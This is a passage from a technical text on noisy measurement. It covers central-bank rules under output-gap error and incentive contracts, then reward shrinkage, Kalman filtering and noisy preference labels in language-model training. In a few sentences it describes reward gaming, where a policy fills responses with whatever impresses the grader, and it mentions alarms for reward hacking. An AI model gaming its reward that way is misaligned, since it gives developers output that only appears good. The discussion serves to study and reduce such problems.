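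Smets (1998), in *Output Gap Uncertainty*, estimated a small model of the American economy on data from 1962 to 1997. The standard error of the estimated gap was slightly more than 1 percentage point, so an estimate had to reach about 2 per cent before it differed significantly from zero. He then calculated the best weights for several rules, first as if the central bank knew the gap and then with the estimated error. The best weights minimise a loss that combines the variability of inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate.

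| Rule | Loss, gap known | Loss, gap estimated | Weight on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted rule | 1.42 | 2.15 | unchanged |
| Taylor rule | 1.59 | 2.29 | falls from 2.06 to 1.45 |
| Inflation forecast only | 2.63 | 2.63 | none |

The unrestricted rule uses every variable in the model. Its weights stay the same, as certainty equivalence predicts, and its loss rises by half. The Taylor rule uses only two inputs, so their weights must also account for the variables it omits. The best weights therefore depend on how all these variables move together, which measurement error changes. The weight on the gap falls by 30 per cent, and the weight on inflation falls from 1.34 to 1.17, even though the bank observes inflation accurately.

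The decline is steeper with larger errors. At a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, the best weight on the gap is around the 0.5 that Taylor proposed, and above 1.6 points it is zero. Economists had wondered why central banks respond to the output gap less than economic models imply they should. Smets concluded that measurement error explains part of the difference, but that explaining all of it would require much larger errors or a strong wish to keep interest rates steady. Peersman and Smets (1999), in *The Taylor Rule*, used a model of the euro area built from the data of five countries and also found that a Taylor rule with well-chosen weights performed quite well compared with the best unrestricted rule.

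The data a central bank has when it sets interest rates can differ greatly from the revised data researchers use years later. Athanasios Orphanides compared the two for the United States and found the real-time figures noisy enough to justify fairly small weights in a Taylor rule. In *Complexity and Monetary Policy*, Orphanides and Wieland also document substantial errors in measuring the euro area's output gap.

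Such errors can do lasting damage if they persist. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, describes simulations by Orphanides and John Williams in which the public must infer the central bank's inflation target from experience. In one, the bank tries to hold unemployment close to its "natural" rate, the level consistent with stable inflation, but has misjudged that rate. Its strong response to the mistaken estimate keeps pushing the economy in the wrong direction and unsettles inflation expectations that had been stable. Under a rule that accommodates inflation, the public comes to believe that the target has risen by 5 percentage points, although the bank has not changed it.

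Swanson considers a rule that acts on raw data. In his model, a policymaker cannot see the state of the economy but can see the output gap and inflation, which both depend on it. The best policy is certainty-equivalent, meaning that it responds to the estimated state as it would to the true one. An equivalent rule that responds directly to the gap and inflation has weights that depend on how noisy each one is. As the gap becomes noisier, the best rule responds less to it and more to inflation.

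The same effect appears in the heated room if it has two thermometers with independent errors. When both errors have a variance of 1, the best estimate of V is 0.44 times the first reading plus 0.44 times the second. If the first thermometer's error variance rises to 4, its weight falls to 0.17 and the second's rises to 0.67. Similarly, if a designer combines a verifier with a reward model and one becomes less reliable, the other should get more weight, because scaling down both would waste good information.

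Swanson distinguishes between raw figures, which equal the truth plus an independent error, and best estimates, from which the truth differs by an unpredictable amount. Only raw figures need shrinking, because whoever produced a best estimate has already allowed for the noise. Shrinking the room's reading twice, to 0.64z, would raise the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.93.

A reward score may be a raw reading, such as a single rater's mark, or closer to a best estimate, such as the output of a network trained to minimise its squared error in predicting marks. Auditors can distinguish the two by plotting a more accurate measure against the score. The slope of the best-fitting line shows how strongly to respond to the score. The slope is 0.8 in the running example. It would be 1 if the score were already a best estimate, provided that the errors of the more accurate measure are unrelated to the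 score.

### Rewarding someone who responds

Unlike a heater, an employee who earns a bonus cares how performance is measured. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in papers from 1987 and 1991. In the simplest version, a worker chooses an effort e at a personal cost of ce²/2. The employer gains e but observes only z = e + X, where the error X has mean 0 and variance σ². The employer pays the worker a fixed salary plus b times z.

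The worker dislikes risk, and a bonus based on a noisy measure is risky. With risk aversion r, the risk is equivalent to a loss of rb²σ²/2. The worker therefore chooses e to maximise

$$be-\frac{c e^2}{2}-\frac{r b^2\sigma^2}{2},$$

which gives e = b/c. Noise does not change the worker's effort at a given bonus rate, because the risk is the same at every level of effort. It changes the bonus rate the employer should offer, since the salary has to be high enough to compensate the worker for the risk. The joint gain of employer and worker is

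$$\frac{b}{c}-\frac{b^2}{2c}-\frac{r b^2\sigma^2}{2},$$

and it is largest at

$$b=\frac{1}{1+rc\sigma^2}.$$

Take r = c = 1. Without noise, the best bonus rate is 1 and the joint gain is 0.5. If the error variance is 1, the best rate is 0.5 and the joint gain falls to 0.25. An employer who kept the rate at 1 would get twice the effort, but the cost of the extra effort and risk would reduce the joint gain to zero. If the variance is 4, the best rate falls to 0.2.

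The formula for the bonus rate b resembles the one for λ, and both b and λ fall as the noise grows, but for different reasons. Shrinkage corrects an estimate, so λ depends on how much the true values vary. The bonus rate depends on how much the worker dislikes risk, and if r = 0 the best rate is 1 however noisy the measure is.

Holmström and Milgrom gave another reason for weak incentives, which applies even without noise or risk aversion. Most jobs include tasks that the employer cannot measure, and time spent on one task leaves less for another. For example, suppose a teacher divides her effort between drilling for a test, e₁, and all her other teaching, e₂. She gets a bonus of b per unit of drilling and a personal satisfaction of 0.5 per unit of either. The disutility of her effort is ½(e₁² + e₂² + e₁e₂), so more work on one task makes the other more tiring. The school values other teaching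 three times as much as drilling.

| Bonus rate b | Drilling | Other teaching | Value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The measured result triples while the value to the school falls by a quarter. In this example the test measures drilling without error, and the problem comes from using it to represent the whole job. A more precise test could make matters worse, because the formula for b would then give a larger bonus. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task.

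### What carries over to training a policy

Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which corresponds to a worker with r = 0, so risk gives no reason to weaken the reward. The problem of unmeasured tasks remains, because a policy can also improve on what the reward covers at the expense of what it leaves out. For example, if a policy fills a response of limited length with whatever impresses the grader, it leaves less room for substance.

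The effect of random error depends on whether it is resampled or persistent. Resampled error that averages zero leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as the running example showed, but it makes the best policy harder to find. If one response is truly worth 1 more than another and the error variance is 1, each response needs eight readings before the true difference is twice the standard error of the measured difference. With an error variance of 4, each needs 32. Multiplying all the rewards by 0.8 would not reduce the number of readings needed, because it shrinks the signal and the noise in the same proportion. At most it acts like a smaller learning rate, which limits how far each unlucky batch can move the policy.

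Persistent error can change which policy is best. Here shrinkage has a purpose, and it turns out to be the same as a larger KL penalty. A designer who knew V would want to maximise the expected true value minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This objective is linear in V, so by the logic of certainty equivalence a designer who knows only U can replace V with its best estimate. In the running example that is λU, and

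$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\lambda U]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

The λ outside the brackets multiplies the whole objective and does not affect which policy maximises it. Shrinking the reward by λ therefore has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by λ. With λ = 0.8, a coefficient of 0.1 becomes 0.125. If the true values of V have a nonzero mean, the best estimate also includes a constant, but this does not affect which policy is best as long as the constant is the same for every response to a prompt.

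The size of the effect follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(U(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their measured rewards differ by 1, a policy trained with β = 0.5 gives the higher-scoring one 7.4 times as often as the other. Dividing β by 0.8 reduces this to about 5 times as often.

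The right λ for this correction is the reliability among responses to the same prompt. When that reliability is 0.5, as in the earlier example of prompts that differ in difficulty, β should double. The calculation also assumes the errors of different responses are unrelated. If a reward model makes similar mistakes on similar responses, the best estimate for one response depends on the scores of the others, and a single factor cannot account for this dependence. A developer who chose β by checking trained policies against a better measure has already allowed for the noise in the reward and should not also divide β by λ.

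A developer can shrink right-or-wrong verdicts in the same way, by replacing each verdict with the probability that the response is right. On prompts where 5 per cent of responses are right, that probability was 27 per cent after a pass and 2 per cent after a fail for the verifier in the audit example, so a pass should earn only 0.25 more than a fail. The difference is 0.63 where half the responses are right, and about 0.4 where 80 per cent are. The verifier should therefore have the most influence on prompts of medium difficulty. Group normalisation cancels this rescaling within a group, so a developer who uses GRPO would have to multiply the advantages by the difference instead.

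Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change which response ranks highest, so it has no effect on a system that picks the top-scoring response. Shrinkage helps only when the size of the difference between scores matters, such as when the reward is weighed against a KL penalty.

Rankings can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose response A has a score of 3 from a hurried grader whose error variance is 4, and response B has a score of 2 from a careful grader whose error variance is 1. The true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, so the reliabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. The best estimates of the true values are then 1.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is probably better despite its lower score. To take reliability into account, developers have to record how each score was produced, for instance which grader gave it or how many tests it was based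 on.

Equal shrinkage also leaves systematic errors in place. If a grader adds 1 point to every long answer, multiplying all scores by 0.8 shrinks that bonus to 0.8 points, but it shrinks a 1-point difference in real quality by the same amount, so a long answer that outranked a better short one still outranks it.

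## Filtering and smoothing the reward signal

The heating system acted on a single reading, but training produces a long series of readings, and the quantity they measure changes with the policy. Averaging the rewards from many batches of prompts reduces the noise, but the older batches measure earlier versions of the policy.

A *filter* estimates the present value of a changing quantity from the readings so far. A *smoother* estimates a past value and also uses the readings that came later. A nurse deciding tonight whether a patient's temperature is rising can only filter, but a doctor who reviews the chart a week later can smooth, which makes it easier to distinguish the start of a fever from one odd reading.

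### The Kalman filter

The standard filter for this problem comes from Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960. Let s be the quantity to track, such as the policy's true average reward, and let z be a noisy reading of it. At each step t,

$$s_t=s_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad z_t=s_t+e_t.$$

The drift w has variance Q and the noise e has variance R. Both have mean zero and are unrelated from one step to the next. Let ŝ be the current estimate and P its error variance. The filter repeats three steps.

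1. It predicts. The drift averages zero, so the best prediction is still ŝ, but the error variance grows to M = P + Q.
2. It corrects. A reading z arrives and the estimate moves part of the way towards it, to ŝ + K(z − ŝ). The fraction K is the *gain*. The new error variance is (1 − K)²M + K²R, which is smallest at K = M/(M + R).
3. It updates the error variance, which at this gain is P = (1 − K)M.

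The expression in the second step is the heating system's expected loss, with M and R in place of 4 and 1. So the gain is the reliability of the new reading, given the information already in the filter. Where certainty equivalence holds, a controller can treat the estimate as exact.

The gain soon settles, at the point where each reading removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. The error variance is then

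$$P=\frac{\sqrt{Q^2+4QR}-Q}{2}.$$

With a drift variance of 1 and a noise variance of 2, P = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Before each reading M is 2, so the gain is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If the noise variance is 12 instead, P is (7 − 1)/2 = 3, M is 4 and the gain is 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25. If the estimate is 10 and the next reading is 14, the estimate moves to 12 with a gain of 0.5 and to 11 with a gain of 0.25.

A filter with a lower gain takes longer to catch up after a real change. If s jumps by 10, a filter with a gain of 0.5 is still short by 0.6 on average after four readings, and one with a gain of 0.25 is short by 3.2. If s rises by 1 at every step, the first filter ends up 1 behind and the second 3 behind.

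A smoother avoids most of this lag by combining the filter's estimate with a second estimate that runs backwards from later readings.

| | Noise variance 2 | Noise variance 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Error variance of one reading | 2 | 12 |
| Error variance of the filter | 1 | 3 |
| Error variance of the smoother | 0.67 | 1.71 |

### Why hindsight flatters a rule

A smoother does no better than a filter at the latest step, because there are no later readings to use, and its estimate for that step will change as new readings arrive. Economists have this problem when they estimate the output gap. They usually fit a trend to output and measure the distance from it, but the trend is hardest to estimate at the end of the data, which is where a central bank has to act.

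Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, compared several ways of fitting the trend in output. Later revisions to the estimated gap were about as large as the gap itself and highly persistent, so a central bank that misjudged the gap in one quarter would tend to misjudge it in the same direction in the next. Revisions to the published output figures mattered, but most of the problem came from estimating the trend at the end of the sample. According to the working-paper version, methods that also used inflation data were no more reliable.

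Testing a rule on the revised series therefore makes the rule look better than it would have been in use. In the first case in the table, the study would use estimates with an error variance of 0.67, while anyone following the rule would have to use estimates with an error variance of 1. The same happens when a developer tests a stopping rule on old training curves smoothed with a window centred on each step. A fair test replays the run and gives the rule only the readings available at each point.

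*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that unreliable estimates need not mislead users. It recommends treating a real-time estimate as a forecast and publishing a range around it. The filter's error variance P provides such a range if Q and R are right.

### Filtering the baseline

Most filters in reinforcement learning leave the reward alone and estimate the *baseline*, the amount that the algorithm subtracts from a reward to get the advantage. In GRPO it is the group's mean. A baseline b that does not depend on the response has no effect on the average update, because

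$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

A better baseline makes the updates less noisy, so training may be faster or more stable, but it does not change which behaviours earn more reward.

*Kalman Filter Enhanced GRPO for Reinforcement Learning-Based Language Model Reasoning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats the rewards for a group of responses to the same prompt as noisy measurements of one underlying value. Its method, KRPO, passes the rewards through a Kalman filter, subtracts the filter's estimate from each reward and divides by the square root of P, the variance of that estimate. KRPO restarts the filter for every prompt and processes the responses in arbitrary order, so it does not track drift over training.

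The KRPO experiments set Q to 0.00001 and R to 0.01, and used groups of 12. With so little drift, the filter is close to a plain average. If it starts with no firm prior estimate, its final estimate gives the first reward a weight of 8.1 per cent and the last 8.7 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent each in the group's mean. The divisor differs more, because P depends on Q, R and the number of rewards, but not on their values. Unlike GRPO, KRPO therefore does not give larger advantages to groups whose rewards happen to be close together.

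Wang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two sets of mathematics problems, using a single random seed. KRPO beat GRPO at all three difficulty levels in both sets. On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 18.6 to 20.9 per cent in one set and from 34.0 to 51.9 per cent in the other, with half credit for an answer that merely contained the right one. The main comparison changes both the baseline and the divisor, so filtering may account for little of the gain. The reported p-values of 0.042 and 0.047 match a paired test across the three difficulty levels, a test that does not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

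A filter that runs across training steps also has to track changes in the policy. In *K-Score*, Xia and Li (2025) point out that an ordinary running mean gives the first reading as much weight as the latest, so it falls behind when the policy improves. They replaced the running mean and standard deviation in PPO, an older algorithm, with a Kalman filter's estimate and error variance. The number of training episodes needed to reach a target score fell from 306 to 77 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and from 991 to 750 on LunarLander, a simulated landing.

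They also varied Q on CartPole with R fixed at 1. The gains here follow from the formula above.

| Drift variance Q | Settled gain | Episodes to target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 170 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 98 |

Low gains did best, and among them a tenfold change in Q made little difference. The jump to 170 and back to 98 suggests that chance strongly affects the results, and Xia and Li do not report the spread across seeds. They also stopped each run as soon as it reached the target, which favours lucky runs.

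In a second version, they estimated R during training from the squared differences between readings and predictions. They report that this version learned fastest. But a real jump in the reward also produces large differences, which raise the estimate of R and lower the gain just when the filter should adapt quickly.

PPO normally gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that predicts the reward from the prompt and the response so far. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses when a critic is a better baseline than the batch's mean reward. Both estimate the true expected reward at a given point. The critic's error variance is P_A. The mean ignores differences between points, so its error variance is the variance of the true values, P_B. The best mixture of the two weights the critic by P_B/(P_A + P_B), which is a Kalman gain.

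With P_B = 4 and P_A = 1, the calculation is the same as for the heating system, and the critic should get a weight of 0.8. But nobody can observe P_A and P_B separately, so Pan and colleagues use the *explained variance*, the share of the variance in rewards that the critic accounts for:

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward}-\text{critic's prediction})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward})}=\frac{P_B-P_A}{P_B+R}.$$

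It is positive exactly when the critic has the smaller error variance. EVPO computes it for each batch and uses the critic if it is positive and the mean otherwise. Switching is less accurate than the ideal mixture of the two, most of all when they are equally good. If both error variances are 4, an equal mixture would have an error variance of 2, but switching leaves it at 4.

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters on two grid puzzles and a shopping task, and one with 7 billion on mathematics. These are the best validation success rates, in per cent:

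| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice) | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

In PPO's run on Sokoban, the critic explained little of the variance for about the first 150 steps. Replacing the critic with the mean early in training helped, as did training the critic alone first. In tests of switching points between −0.2 and 0.2, zero worked best. Each score is the highest a run reached on 32 problems with 16 attempts each, so it is probably somewhat too high. The theory guarantees a lower-variance baseline only if the explained variance is known exactly, but Pan and colleagues give no bound for the error in estimating it from one batch. EVPO also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the comparison with GRPO does not isolate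 the choice of baseline.

### Filtering the importance ratio

Training often makes several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. The algorithm corrects for this with the *importance ratio*, a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio can vary sharply between neighbouring tokens and make the updates unstable.

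*Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces KPO, which runs a Kalman filter over the logarithms of the ratios in a response, using only the current and earlier tokens at each step. In the main version, Q is a millionth of the noise variance, so the gain settles at about 0.001. Filtering cut the ratio's variance within a response from 0.19 to 0.0001 and lengthened the average run of tokens with a ratio above 1 from 1.6 to 120. The filtered ratio is almost constant within each response, so KPO resembles GSPO, an earlier method that uses a single ratio for each response.

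They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems and measured average accuracy over 16 attempts. On AIME 2025, a competition set, accuracy was 23.1 per cent with GRPO, 29.2 with GSPO and 36.9 with KPO. On MATH500, a larger and easier set, the figures were 85.7, 87.4 and 89.4. KPO's main version did slightly worse than GRPO on one of the six sets, Minerva. The methods also differed in how tightly they clipped the ratios, which could explain part of the gap in accuracy.

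He et al. also tried weaker smoothing. With Q at a ten-thousandth of the noise variance, the training reward was slightly lower. At a hundredth, it was much lower and declined in the second half of training. The filter is also hard to run in parallel, because each token's estimate depends on the one before.

The ratio is the exact correction for each token, not a noisy measurement of it, apart from numerical mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Smoothing the ratio therefore makes updates steadier but adds some bias, and it does not reduce errors in the reward.

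### Smoothing the reward itself

*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) changes the reward for agents that learn a model of their environment, including a network that predicts rewards, and then practise inside the model. If a task gives a reward of 1 only at step 10, predicting that reward at step 9 produces a squared error of 1 at each of the two steps, or 2 in total. Predicting no reward produces an error of only 1. The network therefore learns to leave out rare rewards, and the agent never practises earning them.

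DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps, so a prediction that is slightly early or late is penalised less. Lee and colleagues compared two symmetric windows, which spread a reward both backwards and forwards, with an exponential average that uses only past rewards. On three simulated robot tasks with rare rewards, the symmetric windows clearly improved on the original algorithm, DreamerV3. On two standard benchmarks where rewards are easy to predict, smoothing made little difference. The main comparisons with rare rewards each used three random seeds.

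The exception was Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. Smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 achievements that any agent reached, but agents with symmetric windows played worse than those without smoothing. Lee and colleagues suspected that false positives were the cause, because a symmetric window trains the network to predict rewards that have not happened yet. They also tested windows that used only past or only future rewards. The past-only window did best and the future-only window worst, and the symmetric and future-only windows produced more false positives.

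### When filtering changes the outcome

Changing the reward can change which policy is best. Lee and colleagues prove that smoothing over past rewards only, with weights adjusted for discounting, does not change the best policy. Their proof does not cover windows that include future rewards. Such a window can leave the total reward of a finished episode unchanged, but it makes the reward at each step depend on what the policy does later, which standard algorithms do not account for.

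Even past-only smoothing can go wrong at the end of an episode, a case their proof does not cover. Suppose a smoothing window gives half of each reward immediately and half at the next step. A policy that earns 10 on the last step receives only 5, because the episode ends before the other half arrives. It then scores lower than a policy that earns 6 earlier. Language models usually receive their reward at the end of a response, so this kind of window would remove part of it.

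Rescaling the reward can also change what a model learns. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of chance events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened, so predicting the true probability earned the most on average. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, this is no longer the case.

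Suppose that the true probability of an event is 0.7 and a group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the prediction of 0.9 scores 0.25 higher. If it does not, the prediction of 0.7 scores 1.10 higher. On average, 0.7 scores higher by 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.15. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two advantages +1 and −1, whatever the size of the difference. Because 0.9 scores higher 70 per cent of the time, its average advantage is +0.4 and training moves towards it. The distortion is less extreme in larger groups, but it grows as the predictions become more overconfident.

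Bereket and Leskovec first used artificial questions with known probabilities. With the division, predictions went to 1 or 99 per cent, the lowest and highest values allowed. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether switching down a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO also gave well-calibrated predictions on both tasks. Accuracy barely changed in either experiment, because it depends only on which side of 50 per cent a prediction falls, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

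A filter can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving a bad outcome in place, because averaging shrinks only resampled error. Suppose the error variance of 1 in the running example consists of 0.4 resampled and 0.6 persistent. Averaging four readings of each response reduces it to 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.604. Reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.85 with four readings and to 0.87 with 100, and more readings cannot raise it above 0.87.

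A Kalman filter cannot detect the persistent part of the error. If it treats the whole error as drawn afresh at each reading and the response's value as fixed, its calculated error variance after 100 readings is 0.01, about a sixtieth of the true figure. Finding the persistent part requires a different measure, as in an audit.

### Choosing the gain

The gain depends on Q and R, and a developer can estimate both. If the developer freezes the policy and scores several batches of prompts, the variance between the batch averages is the noise variance, R. During training, the difference between two successive readings has variance Q + 2R, so subtracting 2R leaves Q. In the first worked case, successive differences would have a variance of 5, so Q = 5 − 2 × 2 = 1.

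Exponential smoothing with a gain of 2/(n + 1) uses data of the same average age as a moving average over n readings. A gain of 0.5 matches a window of 3 readings, and a gain of 0.25 matches a window of 7. The formula for the best gain assumes that drift averages zero, so it gives too low a value when the reward is climbing steadily.

The differences between each new reading and the filter's prediction show whether the gain is right. With the best gain, these differences are uncorrelated. If the gain is too low, the filter smooths too much, so its estimate lags and many readings in a row fall on the same side of it. If the gain is too high, the estimate follows the noise, and a reading above the prediction tends to be followed by one below. In the first worked case, with a gain of 1, successive differences would have a correlation of −0.4.

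The harm from lag also depends on how the estimate is used. A lagging baseline makes the updates noisier but does not change their average direction. Lag matters more in an alarm for reward hacking, because training continues on a bad reward while the alarm waits for more readings. With a gain of 0.25, a filtered estimate of the false positive rate takes about eight audits to reflect 90 per cent of a sudden rise. A gain of 0.5 reduces this to four audits but causes more false alarms.

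## Learning a reward from noisy human preferences

The filters above take a series of numbers as input. When the true objective is something like helpfulness, developers usually start instead from people's choices between pairs of responses. They train a reward model on these choices to score responses, and mistakes in the choices carry over into the scores.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, a rater chooses A with probability

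$$p=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

When two options have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The option with the higher reward has a 75 per cent chance when the gap is 1.10 and a 95 per cent chance when it is 2.94. Inverting the formula gives the reward gap as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that go to the higher-reward option.

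To fit a reward model, developers show the network a pair of responses and compute Δ, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 75 choose A. The total loss is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.75, so the fitted gap between the two scores is about 1.10. Often each pair has only one label, so the network has to pool information from similar pairs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that if the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

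Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Solving the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty for the reward gives r = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the loss above and trains the policy directly on the choices. Wrong labels distort the policy's implicit reward just as they distort a reward model.

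### What flipped labels do to the reward

Suppose that slips reverse a share ε of all choices, whatever the pair. A label favours A either because the rater preferred A and made no slip, or because the rater preferred B and slipped. The observed share of choices for A is therefore

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon.$$

A reward model that takes the labels at face value infers a gap of log(q/(1 − q)). With ε = 0.1, the results are:

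| True preference for A | Observed preference | True gap | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Even if everyone preferred response A, only 90 per cent of the labels would favour it, so no inferred reward gap can exceed log 9 = 2.20. Small gaps shrink by about a fifth, which has the same effect as a somewhat larger KL penalty. The largest gaps shrink by more than half, so a response that 99 per cent of people would reject as dangerous loses most of the penalty it deserves, and a bonus from another part of the reward can more easily outweigh the rest.

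With a constant flip rate below one half, the majority still favours the right response on each pair, but the choices no longer fit any single set of scores. Suppose A is better than B by 2.20 and B is better than C by 2.20, so A is better than C by 4.39. With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the three inferred gaps are 1.52, 1.52 and 2.09, and the first two add up to much more than the third. The network's scores are therefore a compromise that depends on which pairs the raters compared.

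### Correcting for flips

*Label smoothing* is the simplest response. It replaces the loss with (1 − ε)L(Δ) + εL(−Δ), so with ε = 0.1 each label gives a weight of 0.9 to the recorded choice and 0.1 to the other. This stops the network from fitting an extreme gap to a single label and keeps the variance low, but it adds to the compression. If 70 per cent of labels favour A, the smoothed target is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent. The fitted gap is then 0.66, compared with 0.85 under the plain loss and a true gap of 1.10.

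Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss whose average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. Their solution subtracts the reversed label where smoothing adds it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(\Delta)-\varepsilon L(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose 10% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.1) and the better response in a pair scores 2 higher than the other. The clean loss is 0.127. With the correct label, the new loss is 1.125 × 0.127 − 0.125 × 2.127 = −0.123. With the flipped label, it is 1.125 × 2.127 − 0.125 × 0.127 = 2.377. With nine correct labels for every flipped one, the new loss averages 0.127, which equals the clean loss, as intended.

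The correction increases the variance of the loss. The two values differ by Δ/(1 − 2ε), so the flips alone give the loss a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ²/(1 − 2ε)², which is 0.14Δ² when ε is 0.1 and 6Δ² when ε is 0.4. For policies of a simple form and a known flip rate, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That factor is 1.6 when 10 per cent of labels are flipped, 2.8 at 20 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. The loss also has no lower limit, so a network that can memorise individual labels can keep reducing it by widening gaps that already agree with the labels.

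One can also keep the original loss and change what the network predicts. The network's clean preference σ(Δ) becomes (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε, the share of noisy raters expected to make that choice, and training compares this number with the labels. If 70 per cent of labels favour A and ε = 0.1, the best fit is σ(Δ) = 0.75, the correct clean preference. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive an equivalent loss for reward models and for DPO, and call the DPO version UDPO.

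Under the plain loss, the labels that most contradict the network's scores produce the largest gradients, and many of those labels are flips. Under their loss, the gradient is largest at a moderate contradiction (Δ = −1.10 when ε = 0.1) and then fades towards zero. But a network that is confidently wrong about a pair then learns little from a correct label. Accounting for flips also takes more data. With 10 per cent flips, estimating a score gap to a given precision takes 1.75 times as many comparisons as it would without flips if the true preference is 75 per cent, and about 4 times as many if it is 95 per cent.

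Nobody knows the true noise rate, so a developer may set ε too high. Wang and colleagues prove that this does no harm if the better response would win every time without noise, which makes the ideal gap infinite. With graded preferences, an overestimate does harm by making the gap too large. If the labels are clean, 75 per cent favour A and the developer sets ε to 0.2, the fitted preference is (0.75 − 0.2)/0.6 = 92 per cent, and the gap is 2.40 instead of 1.10.

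Some losses can be used without estimating ε. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tests losses for which L(Δ) + L(−Δ) is a constant C. Averaged over flips, such a loss equals (1 − 2ε)L(Δ) + εC, which has its minimum in the same place for any ε below one half. However, the learned reward loses its scale. When 75 per cent of labels favour A, the sigmoid loss, one of the two that the paper applied to language models, keeps falling as the reward gap widens, so the reward can show which response is better but not by how much.

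Other methods try to identify the bad labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels are improbable under the current policy. An extra parameter sets the strength of the reweighting and may need tuning for each use. Filtering drops the suspect pairs entirely. Both approaches assume that a label that contradicts the model is probably a mistake, which is often false for close pairs. With a true preference of 75 per cent and a flip rate of 10 per cent, 300 of 1,000 labels would go against the majority, but only 75 of those would be labelling errors and the other 225 would be genuine minority choices. A filter that removed all 300 would make the raters look unanimous.

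*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each preference pair's label was flipped. It predicts this from the length of the responses, their probability under the policy and the size of the reward gap, and it alternates between updating this noise model and updating the policy. If the estimated flip probability exceeds one half, training can treat the label as reversed. This helps if labelling errors are concentrated in, for example, long responses, but an inaccurate noise model can reverse correct labels.

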